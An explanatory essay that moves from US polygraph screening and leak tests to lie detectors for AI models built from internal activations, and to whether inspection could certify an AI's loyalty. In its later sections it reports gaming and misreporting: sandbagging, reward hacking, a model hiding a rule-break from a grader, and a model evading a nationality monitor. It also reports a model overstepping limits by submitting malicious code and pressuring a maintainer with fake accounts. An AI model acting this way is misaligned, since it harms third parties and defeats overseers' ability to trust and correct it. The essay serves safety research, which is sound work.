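The Energy Department at first decided to change very little. In April 2003 it proposed to keep polygraph screening, and the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, said the department had an obligation "to use the best tools available", according to *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003). The announcement cited the war in Iraq and the war on terrorism. Abraham argued that his policy was compatible with the National Research Council's findings because the department used a failed test only to start an investigation.

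Both senators from New Mexico, where two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories are based, objected. Bingaman doubted the test's accuracy, and Pete Domenici, who chaired the committee that oversaw the department, called the programme "too much an affront". That September McSlarrow told the committee that he had recommended a large cut. The department proposed a narrower programme in January 2005. Its final rule, in October 2006, went further and ended screening without a specific cause, except for random tests.

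Under Abraham's plan, the rules would have covered more than 20,000 people. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. The cut was large, even though the first figure counts people who could have faced a test and the second counts people the department expected to test. The department also had to record every examination on audio and video, which would let a reviewer check how the examiner had handled a reaction.

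Intelligence agencies continued to screen their staff by polygraph, and some tested more people than before, so it is strange that the department said its new policy brought it closer to their practice. After the Webster Commission recommended a counterintelligence polygraph programme, the FBI's screening tests rose from 5,016 in 2002 to 8,904 in 2005, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*. Over the same period, its tests for criminal, counterintelligence and counterterrorism cases fell from 2,539 to 1,771. The Defense Department's annual total more than doubled in a decade to over 43,000 tests, most of them for screening (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

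The agencies gave several reasons for keeping the test. The CIA said classified research showed that the polygraph was accurate enough. The Office of Technology Assessment did not review that research, so its 1983 report does not independently support the claim. The Defense Department emphasised the admissions examinees made. In 2012 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, extended polygraph questioning to leaks. His office said the aim was to "help detect and deter potential leakers", as the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported.

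Supporters also argued that no better tool existed for detecting deception. The National Research Council partly agreed, finding no alternative that outperformed the polygraph. But an agency can look for spies without a lie detector. Critics wanted agencies to reinvestigate people more often and examine financial and travel records more thoroughly, since such records had helped expose both Ames and Harold Nicholson.

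The Energy Department may have changed course because its staff had more influence than the CIA's. Its laboratories depended on scientists who could work elsewhere, and senators from the laboratories' states sat on the committee that oversaw the department. People who join the CIA accept the polygraph as a condition of the job, and those who refuse it aren't hired, so they can't complain as employees.

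### Continuous vetting

The critics have since got part of what they wanted. The US government is replacing periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting, in which computers check records on cleared staff all the time. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, had enrolled the Defense Department's cleared workforce by October 2021. Its checks use criminal, terrorism and credit records, reports of suspicious financial activity, foreign travel records, and public and commercial databases.

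A new entry can trigger an automated alert if it bears on whether someone should hold a clearance. Examples include an arrest, a seriously overdue debt or an unusual cash transaction. Staff first check that the record belongs to the right person and that the problem is new and serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather more facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps the clearance.

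The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the government's personnel vetting on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018 and kept it there in February 2025. One reason was repeated delays to a new computer system for the whole vetting process, which the Defense Department had planned to finish in 2019.

Ames left several kinds of evidence that such checks might have found:

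| What Ames did | Whether automated checks would probably have flagged it |
|---|---|
| Deposited $13,000 in cash in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986 | Yes, since the Treasury had reports of both deposits |
| Kept most other cash deposits under $10,000 | Only if a bank noticed the pattern and reported it |
| Made foreign trips without declaring them | Yes, if the checks compared travel records with his declarations |
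| Bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage | Perhaps, because property records are public, but credit checks mostly look for debt |
| Spent far more than his salary | Probably not from credit records alone, since a routine check in 1990 showed nothing unusual |
| Met a Soviet diplomat without reporting it | No, because the evidence was in FBI files on the diplomat's contacts |
| Drank heavily and slept at his desk | No, unless it led to an arrest or a formal report |

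The first deposit is the most important because an alert about it in 1985 would have reached the CIA four years before a colleague reported Ames's spending, and before he had passed any polygraph as a spy. A single deposit of $13,000 has many innocent explanations, but a second one the next year would have given an investigator a reason to ask for his bank records.

Continuous vetting would have delivered the reports of both deposits sooner, but someone would still have had to investigate them. When the CIA received the reports in January 1990, nobody followed them up properly.

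Spies are so rare that nearly all alerts, like nearly all failed polygraphs, will concern people who are not spies. But an alert refers to a particular event that an investigator can check. For example, an employee can show that a $13,000 deposit came from selling a car, but has no similar way to prove what caused a reaction to a question about espionage.

A careful spy could avoid many of these checks. If the KGB had paid Ames through a European bank, as he had hoped, US databases might have shown nothing.

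### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

US departments have recently used polygraphs to look for people who talk to the press. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees for this purpose, according to Michigan Public. A Homeland Security spokeswoman said, "We can, should, and will polygraph personnel." A Defense Department memo that March had also allowed polygraphs in a leak investigation.

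Some of the inquiries concerned minor disclosures. *Trump officials are using polygraph tests to flush out even minor leaks*, by Taylor, Hesson and colleagues at Reuters, draws on conversations with nine current and former federal employees, who described a concerted effort to expose leaks. Maschke told the Los Angeles Times that officials had used polygraphs on and off since the 1990s to scare sources away from reporters. If he is right, the tests could work without identifying a leaker, but they could also discourage employees from speaking to reporters about matters that aren't secret.

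The Pentagon's polygraph policy changed more than once. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the White House had told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stop polygraphing staff after Patrick Weaver, one of his advisers, complained that he might soon have to take a test (Macias, 2025, *White House orders Hegseth to stop polygraphs on Pentagon staff*). By October officials had drafted a plan for random polygraphs at Pentagon headquarters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Alan Saquella, a polygraph examiner, had warned in April that testing people at random wastes resources and damages morale. Random tests may have these drawbacks even if they are the better deterrent.

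In summer 2026, newspapers reported that the war with Iran had left the United States short of long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. Military investigators then gave polygraph tests to 50 officers and civilian officials connected with the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military leaders, according to The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026). The investigators did not test General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the FBI took no part.

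That September, CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* described several dozen tests. Some were given to combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. Two of its sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media. Another said that, because so few people had access to the figures, there was concern that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service.

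These tests had two advantages over routine screening. A particular leak had occurred and few people could have been responsible, so a leaker was much more likely to be among those tested than a spy is to be in an ordinary workforce. The examiners could also ask about a known disclosure.

Even so, the absence of failures is weak evidence about whether one of the 50 was the leaker. Suppose 49 of them were innocent and the examiners used the strict setting from the National Research Council's example, at which 16 percent of truthful people fail. About eight innocent people should have failed, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 5,000. For an even chance that no innocent person fails, the threshold must be lenient enough to fail only about 1.4 percent of them. In the Council's model, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 would then catch about 35 percent of leakers, and one with an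 index of 0.80 would catch about 16 percent.

Suppose investigators had thought there was a 50 percent chance that one of the 50 was the leaker. If nobody failed tests this lenient, that chance would fall only to about 40 percent with the more accurate test, or 46 percent with the less accurate one, so the result is slight evidence that the leaker was someone else.

The examiners may have used a stricter threshold at first and then passed people who explained their reactions or did better on a retest. Ames passed this way twice. A source who knew only the final results could truthfully say that nobody had failed. An official could also have truthfully denied speaking to the media after giving the figures to a colleague who shared them with a reporter.

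Brian O'Neill, who worked for the CIA for 27 years, was wary of how certain such tests can seem. The headline of his article, *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026), calls them "more theater than fact". The tests did not stop officials from talking to the press, since CBS News learned about them from anonymous officials. To find the leaker, investigators would do better to establish who had opened the munitions figures before they appeared in the news, and which of those people had been in contact with the reporters.

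## Lie detectors that read an AI model's internal activity

A polygraph examiner measures only a few bodily signals, while researchers who run an AI model on their own computers can record every number it calculates while producing an answer. But lie detectors built from those numbers have worked almost perfectly in some experiments and worse than guessing in others, and it's not clear that the lies in these experiments resemble the ones people worry about.

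### How a probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for it, usually several thousand long. These lists are the model's activations. They contain information such as the language of the text and the word the model is likely to write next, but a person can't tell from the raw numbers what each one does.

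A probe reduces the list to a single score. To build one, researchers collect answers that they can label as honest or deceptive and record the model's activations for each. They then look for the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the two groups. Most use a standard statistical method called logistic regression:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights. To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results; b shifts the total up or down. A computer adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction, and the further an answer's activations lie in that direction, the higher its deception score. Someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is classed as deceptive.

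Suppose a model had only two activations. Researchers record three honest answers, at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and three lies, at (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 4). A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average honest answer, (2, 2), from the average lie, (5, 3). This gives (3, 1), so an answer's score is three times its first activation plus its second. The honest answers score 5, 7 and 12, and the lies score 15, 17 and 22. A threshold of 13 separates the lies from the honest answers.

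The researchers then try the probe on four new answers:

| New answer | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement about geography | (2, 3) | 9 | Passes, correctly |
| A lie like those in the training examples | (5, 1) | 16 | Fails, correctly |
| A bedtime story | (5, 3) | 18 | Fails: a false positive |
| A different kind of lie | (1, 7) | 10 | Passes: a false negative |

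In this example, the first number records whether the text is meant as plain fact or as make-believe. All three training lies happened to score high on it, so the probe learned to detect make-believe. The researchers could not have discovered this from the original six answers.

The danger is greater with real models. If each answer has several thousand activations and there are only a few hundred training examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if someone labelled the answers by tossing a coin. A probe's success on its own training examples therefore means very little. Researchers have to test it on new honest and dishonest answers, preferably ones that differ from the training examples in every other way.

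### Experiments with probes

The first probes, in 2023, were meant to distinguish true statements from false ones. They were fragile. Researchers later found that one set of probes misclassified statements from its own training data when the word "not" was added.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method and tests it further. The researchers give a model the same true statement twice, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They tell the model to pretend to be an honest person before one copy and a deceptive person before the other. The wording of the statement is identical, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. They also leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't use the point at which the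 statement turns out true or false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probe on much more elaborate lies. In one scenario, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and hides this from its boss. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's accuracy index (AUROC in AI papers) was above 0.96 on these datasets, but it sometimes flagged honest answers.

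Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on a different model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and got much weaker results. They tested it on ten datasets. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, and others from Liars' Bench, a large 2025 collection of honest and deceptive answers in six kinds of situation. These are some of the accuracy indexes:

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best probe for that dataset |
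|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on known facts (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An index of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because it means honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the researchers told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and then a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect the probe reacts when a model departs from its assigned role, even if the role calls for a lie.

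They also trained 2,000 probes to find out what affects their accuracy. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, while the choice of layer and of training facts each accounted for less than 3 percent. So they wrote separate instructions for sixteen kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration. The right-hand column of the table shows the best of these sixteen probes for each dataset.

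That column somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing how all of them had done. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The choice was therefore partly repeatable, but a company would have to know in advance which kind of lie to look for. The best single probe for all ten datasets averaged only 0.721.

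When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its index was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The activations clearly differed between honest and deceptive answers, but the difference varied from one dataset to the next, so a probe trained on one kind of lie often missed another. To get the near-perfect result, a company would need many examples of the kind of lie it wanted to detect.

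A probe with a high index can also perform poorly at the threshold a company would actually use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, reports a probe for falsification with an index of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2 percent of innocent turns (single steps in an agent's work) raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8 percent of falsifications. With the threshold set so that only 1 percent did, it caught 18.9 percent. The bell-curve model from the polygraph calculations would predict about 79 and 71 percent. The probe did worse because a few innocent turns scored higher than most of the real falsifications.

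Even a 2 percent false alarm rate is high for an agent that works in many steps. If an honest agent takes 50 turns to finish a task, and each turn independently has a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

The agents in this experiment were Google's Gemini models, but the researchers took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed records of the agents' work. The probe therefore had no access to the internal activity of the model that lied. It could only detect signs of deception in the written record, which a careful reader might also notice.

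A probe is most useful if it catches lies that such a reader would miss. To test this, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim designed a comparison in 2025 between a monitor that sees only the transcript and one that also gets a probe's scores. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack and colleagues confirmed that the probes often fired at fiction and role-play, as the imaginary probe above did at the bedtime story. A monitor that also reads the transcript could at least discount those alarms.

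Some newer results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) describes a test in which models made up their own lies instead of repeating false answers supplied by the researchers. A statistic computed from the models' activations separated every lie from the truthful answers, with an index of 1.0. It worked just as well when the researchers told the models to sound natural and confident so that the user would suspect nothing.

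This answers the objection that probes only detect a model repeating someone else's falsehood. But the model had different instructions when it lied than when it cooperated, and the instructions alone could have changed its activations. Telling a model to hide a lie is also a much weaker test of a detector than training the model to evade it.

Other researchers look for misconduct that is easier to verify. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, so it has an interest in this result. But cheating on a programming task usually leaves evidence in the code, so researchers can check whether an example is correctly labeled as cheating without knowing what the model intended.

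### Tools that translate activations into text

A probe can only detect what its makers thought to look for. Two newer kinds of tool turn activations into sentences, so investigators can ask different questions or find something they did not expect.

The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator might ask the oracle whether the other model believes it is being tested. Training an oracle takes fairly little computing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip.

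Their answers are less dependable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vagueness among their faults. An oracle might also infer the nearby text from the activations and guess a plausible answer from that text. Its answer could then be correct without revealing anything hidden in the model.

The question can also influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewording the questions changed their oracles' test scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up theory about memorable brand names.

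These researchers, who work at Anthropic, prefer a second tool that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Anthropic trains the two together to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

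error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V(h) is the description of activation h, and R reconstructs the activation from that description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be less accurate. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out a good deal of each activation.

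This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Anthropic first trained them on ordinary summaries of text. It then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

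An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

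Polygraph examiners can't run this kind of experiment, because they can't change the thought they believe caused a reaction and see whether the person then behaves differently.

Anthropic has also used the tool on models before releasing them. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to the program. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to someone grading the work and presented the line as a way to mislead them. The model's answer mentioned neither the grader nor any attempt to mislead.

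Researchers also used the tool to find signs that models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming test and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one token referred to a test. The percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspected it was being tested.

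The method can also miss suspicion that the model has written down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the tool found fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own text contained. The 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the passage where the model expressed suspicion, and the tool found no sign of it even in the tokens right next to that passage.

The descriptions contain many errors too. One described a poem as including the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several tokens in a row. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it, and nobody can check a claim about a model's unspoken reasoning that way.

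It is also unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details, and proposed a different training method to limit this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tools could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse later, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the tools more useful for investigations.

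A probe needs little more than a multiplication and a sum for each activation, so a company can run it all the time. An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. It would make more sense to use probes to select passages and then run an autoencoder only on those.

Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on released models already use tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says the company wants them because investigators have mostly relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems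 without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious and describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Whether the lies in these experiments are real

Researchers need examples of lies to measure a lie detector's accuracy. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have the right ones. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had helped to build the 2025 probe that detected insider trading and sandbagging. They are mainly concerned about strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. A model that did this could behave well in every test and then act differently once people relied on it.

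Much deception is not strategic. A stick insect fools birds without intending to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be reasoning about what its owner believes, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a model that was trained to summarise loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without representing the reason for it. A detector that did not flag the summaries would be wrong in the first case and arguably right in the second.

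An experiment at Anthropic shows how a model's reflex can look like a strategy of deliberately giving dangerous people wrong answers. *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model's accuracy dropped to 48.1 percent.

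But a model that misled every such user would score close to zero, and 48.1 percent is about what guessing would produce. The researchers traced much of the effect to a single internal feature connected with refusing requests, which stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. When they suppressed that feature, accuracy rose back to 93 percent. Anthropic calls the work preliminary, but it suggests the model was partly refusing to answer rather than carrying out a plan to deceive.

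Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. Models usually behave honestly by default, so researchers often get them to say false things by putting them in a story. One MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has to assure the president that no documents have gone missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including "I snap to attention". It may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to fool anyone.

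Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such instructions were likely to come from real users. Larger and newer models mostly found them implausible, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to guess who had written them, it often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. Still, the same doubt applies to the insider trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The 2025 probe may have succeeded there because it can detect strategic lying, or only because it can detect a model playing a dishonest character.

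Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. A researcher who knew its real identity would label these answers as lies. But if the instruction had changed what the model believed it was, the answers were honest mistakes, and a good lie detector should not flag them.

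Volunteers in polygraph experiments also lied on instruction, but at least nobody doubted that they knew what they had done.

Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on role-play might also detect real strategic lies, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does. This matters most when a probe raises an alarm and there is no other evidence, because a company would then have to decide whether to delay or withdraw a valuable product based on a score whose error rate it doesn't know.

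One way around the problem, used in Liars' Bench, is to look for any statement that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such lies are easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believed when it made the statement.

They could instead use cases in which the model wrote down its plan to deceive. Those cases are usually clear to label. But a detector trained on them might recognise only lies that come with a written plan, which a person reading the transcript could catch anyway. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, such cases will also make up a smaller share of the lies that matter.

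### Training a model to keep a known secret

Another reply is that researchers can create a liar. They train a model to hold a particular belief or goal, train it to hide this, and then give it to investigators who don't know the secret. The researchers know the right answer because they trained it into the model, whereas polygraph researchers can't create real spies in this way.

Researchers usually implant a belief by writing many documents that treat it as true and training the model on them. Smith and colleagues expected this to solve much of the ground-truth problem but became less optimistic. The training sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible, so researchers have to check that the model holds it. They can't rely on asking the model, because one that hides its secret well will not admit to it. If they choose a secret that is easy to confirm, the model may be a poor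 liar.

Smith and colleagues suggest choosing secrets that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For instance, researchers can train a model to believe that the user is a woman and never to reveal this belief. If its advice changes as expected, the model probably holds the belief. It might still only be acting as if it did, but its behaviour is evidence that doesn't depend on its own account of what it believes.

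The best-known model of this kind meets that condition. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 mistakes supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these supposed mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator could easily notice the chocolate, but it was harder to discover the single motive behind dozens of unrelated habits.

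Earlier investigators had succeeded mainly by searching the model's training data or using tools built from that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the model's motive without that data. The agent could question the model and, in some runs, read descriptions of its activations. With the descriptions, it identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

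This improvement shows that the tool can recover a secret the model had learned to conceal. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description that referred to "known reward model biases". But the agent still failed in more than 85 percent of attempts, and it had several advantages that an inspector of a new model would lack.

The agent was told to identify the cause of the model's misbehaviour, so it knew there was something to find. The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work on the same model had located the relevant signal there. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden motive in a model that had none. Without that false positive rate, a company could not tell how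 seriously to take such a report.

Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt had an independent 13 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of finding the motive at least once. But the attempts, like repeated polygraphs, would not be fully independent, and someone would have to pick the correct report out of ten.

Researchers are also building models to study more specific questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one built to study whether a model can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers used an activation oracle to ask whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They asked with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

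In the audit of the model with the hidden objective, the simplest method, searching the documents from the first stage of training, worked very well. The agent often looked up "reward model" and found the invented Oxford study almost immediately. When the agent could search these documents, descriptions of activations added nothing and may even have distracted it. Similarly, Ames's bank records were far more informative to the CIA than his polygraph charts. But the search worked because the researchers had put the secret into documents that named it. If a model developed a hidden motive by itself, its training data might contain no such documents, and investigators would then have to rely on its behaviour and activations.

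## Whether passing an inspection could certify that an AI system is loyal

One way to decide how far to trust an AI model is to inspect its internals and certify it if it passes.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case for inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Amodei thought behavioural tests detect deception poorly, because a deceptive model may behave well when people are watching. He compared them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be of some use but shouldn't be relied on.

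Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for models, a checkup that would very likely find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI to follow a treatment. Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei strongly expected a dependable scan within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI would arrive sooner.

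The method was far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion or more. By those figures, researchers had found about 3 percent at best. Amodei expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decided whether to release its most capable models. But he did not propose that a clean scan should be enough by itself, and he thought it too early for governments to require one.

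In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why he no longer believed that interpretability research was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still saw the appeal of inspecting a model's internals, because a model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. However, he thought supporters of this approach judged behavioural tests more strictly than their own tools, which make errors and struggle with models that store many concepts in the same numbers.

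Nanda also pointed out that it is hard to prove a model is not deceptive. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99 percent of a model would be enough to rule it out. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. His rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

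Nanda was writing mainly about future systems far more capable than people. For earlier systems, he thought flawed methods could add a good deal of safety if developers used several together. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

Both men expect inspection to find real problems, but they disagree about how reliable it can become. This matters for certification, which depends on how many problems the inspection misses.

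### What a pass would be worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is disloyal, meaning that it would act against the company if it had a good opportunity. (The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one.) The company inspects the model with a test whose accuracy index is 0.90. At the strict setting from the National Research Council's polygraph example, 80 percent of disloyal models fail, and so do 16 percent of loyal ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is disloyal is:

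(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.84) = 0.04 / 0.712, or about 6 percent

At the lenient setting, only 20 percent of disloyal models and 0.4 percent of loyal ones fail, and a model that passes still has a 17 percent chance of being disloyal.

A failed inspection would be more informative. At the strict setting, it would raise the chance of disloyalty from 20 percent to about 56 percent. In the Council's example, an employee who failed the same test had only a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy. The difference comes from the base rate, which is 200 times higher here. If disloyal models are anywhere near this common, a company should take a failed inspection very seriously.

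For a model that passes to have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the inspection could pass only about 0.3 percent of disloyal models, even if it were allowed to fail 16 percent of loyal ones. That requires an accuracy index of about 0.996. The Council's imaginary agency had the same proportion of spies, 1 in 1,000, before anyone had taken a polygraph.

Probes have come close to that index on the kinds of lie they were trained to detect, but the standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested on ten datasets averaged 0.689. A test with that score that caught 80 percent of disloyal models would also fail more than half of loyal ones, and a pass would lower the chance of disloyalty from 20 percent to 10 percent. The AI agent that searched for a model's hidden motive succeeded in at most 15 percent of attempts. Even if such an audit never flagged a loyal model, a single attempt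 that found nothing would lower the chance only from 20 percent to 17.5 percent.

Even these figures may overstate how well an inspection would detect disloyalty. The probes' scores measure how well they classify individual answers, and a disloyal model could answer honestly throughout an inspection. Nobody has measured how well any inspection separates loyal models from disloyal ones, because researchers don't have a collection of models that became disloyal on their own.

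### Where inspecting a model resembles vetting a spy

Like the polygraph, probes react to things other than deception, and researchers have tested them mostly on lies they instructed models to tell. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

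A behavioural test of a model depends on the model not realising it is being tested, because the testers want to know what it would do in ordinary use. A polygraph doesn't require this, and everyone who takes one knows it is a test. Suppose the testers run 1,000 scenarios on a model and see no misconduct. If every run counts, they can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. If they count only the 40 runs in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test, that limit rises to about 7 percent.

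Throwing out the other 960 runs is probably too strict, because a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But the testers can't tell from those runs alone whether it does.

A security incident in July 2026 shows how an innocent explanation can weaken a warning. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise, and had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

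The model might have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

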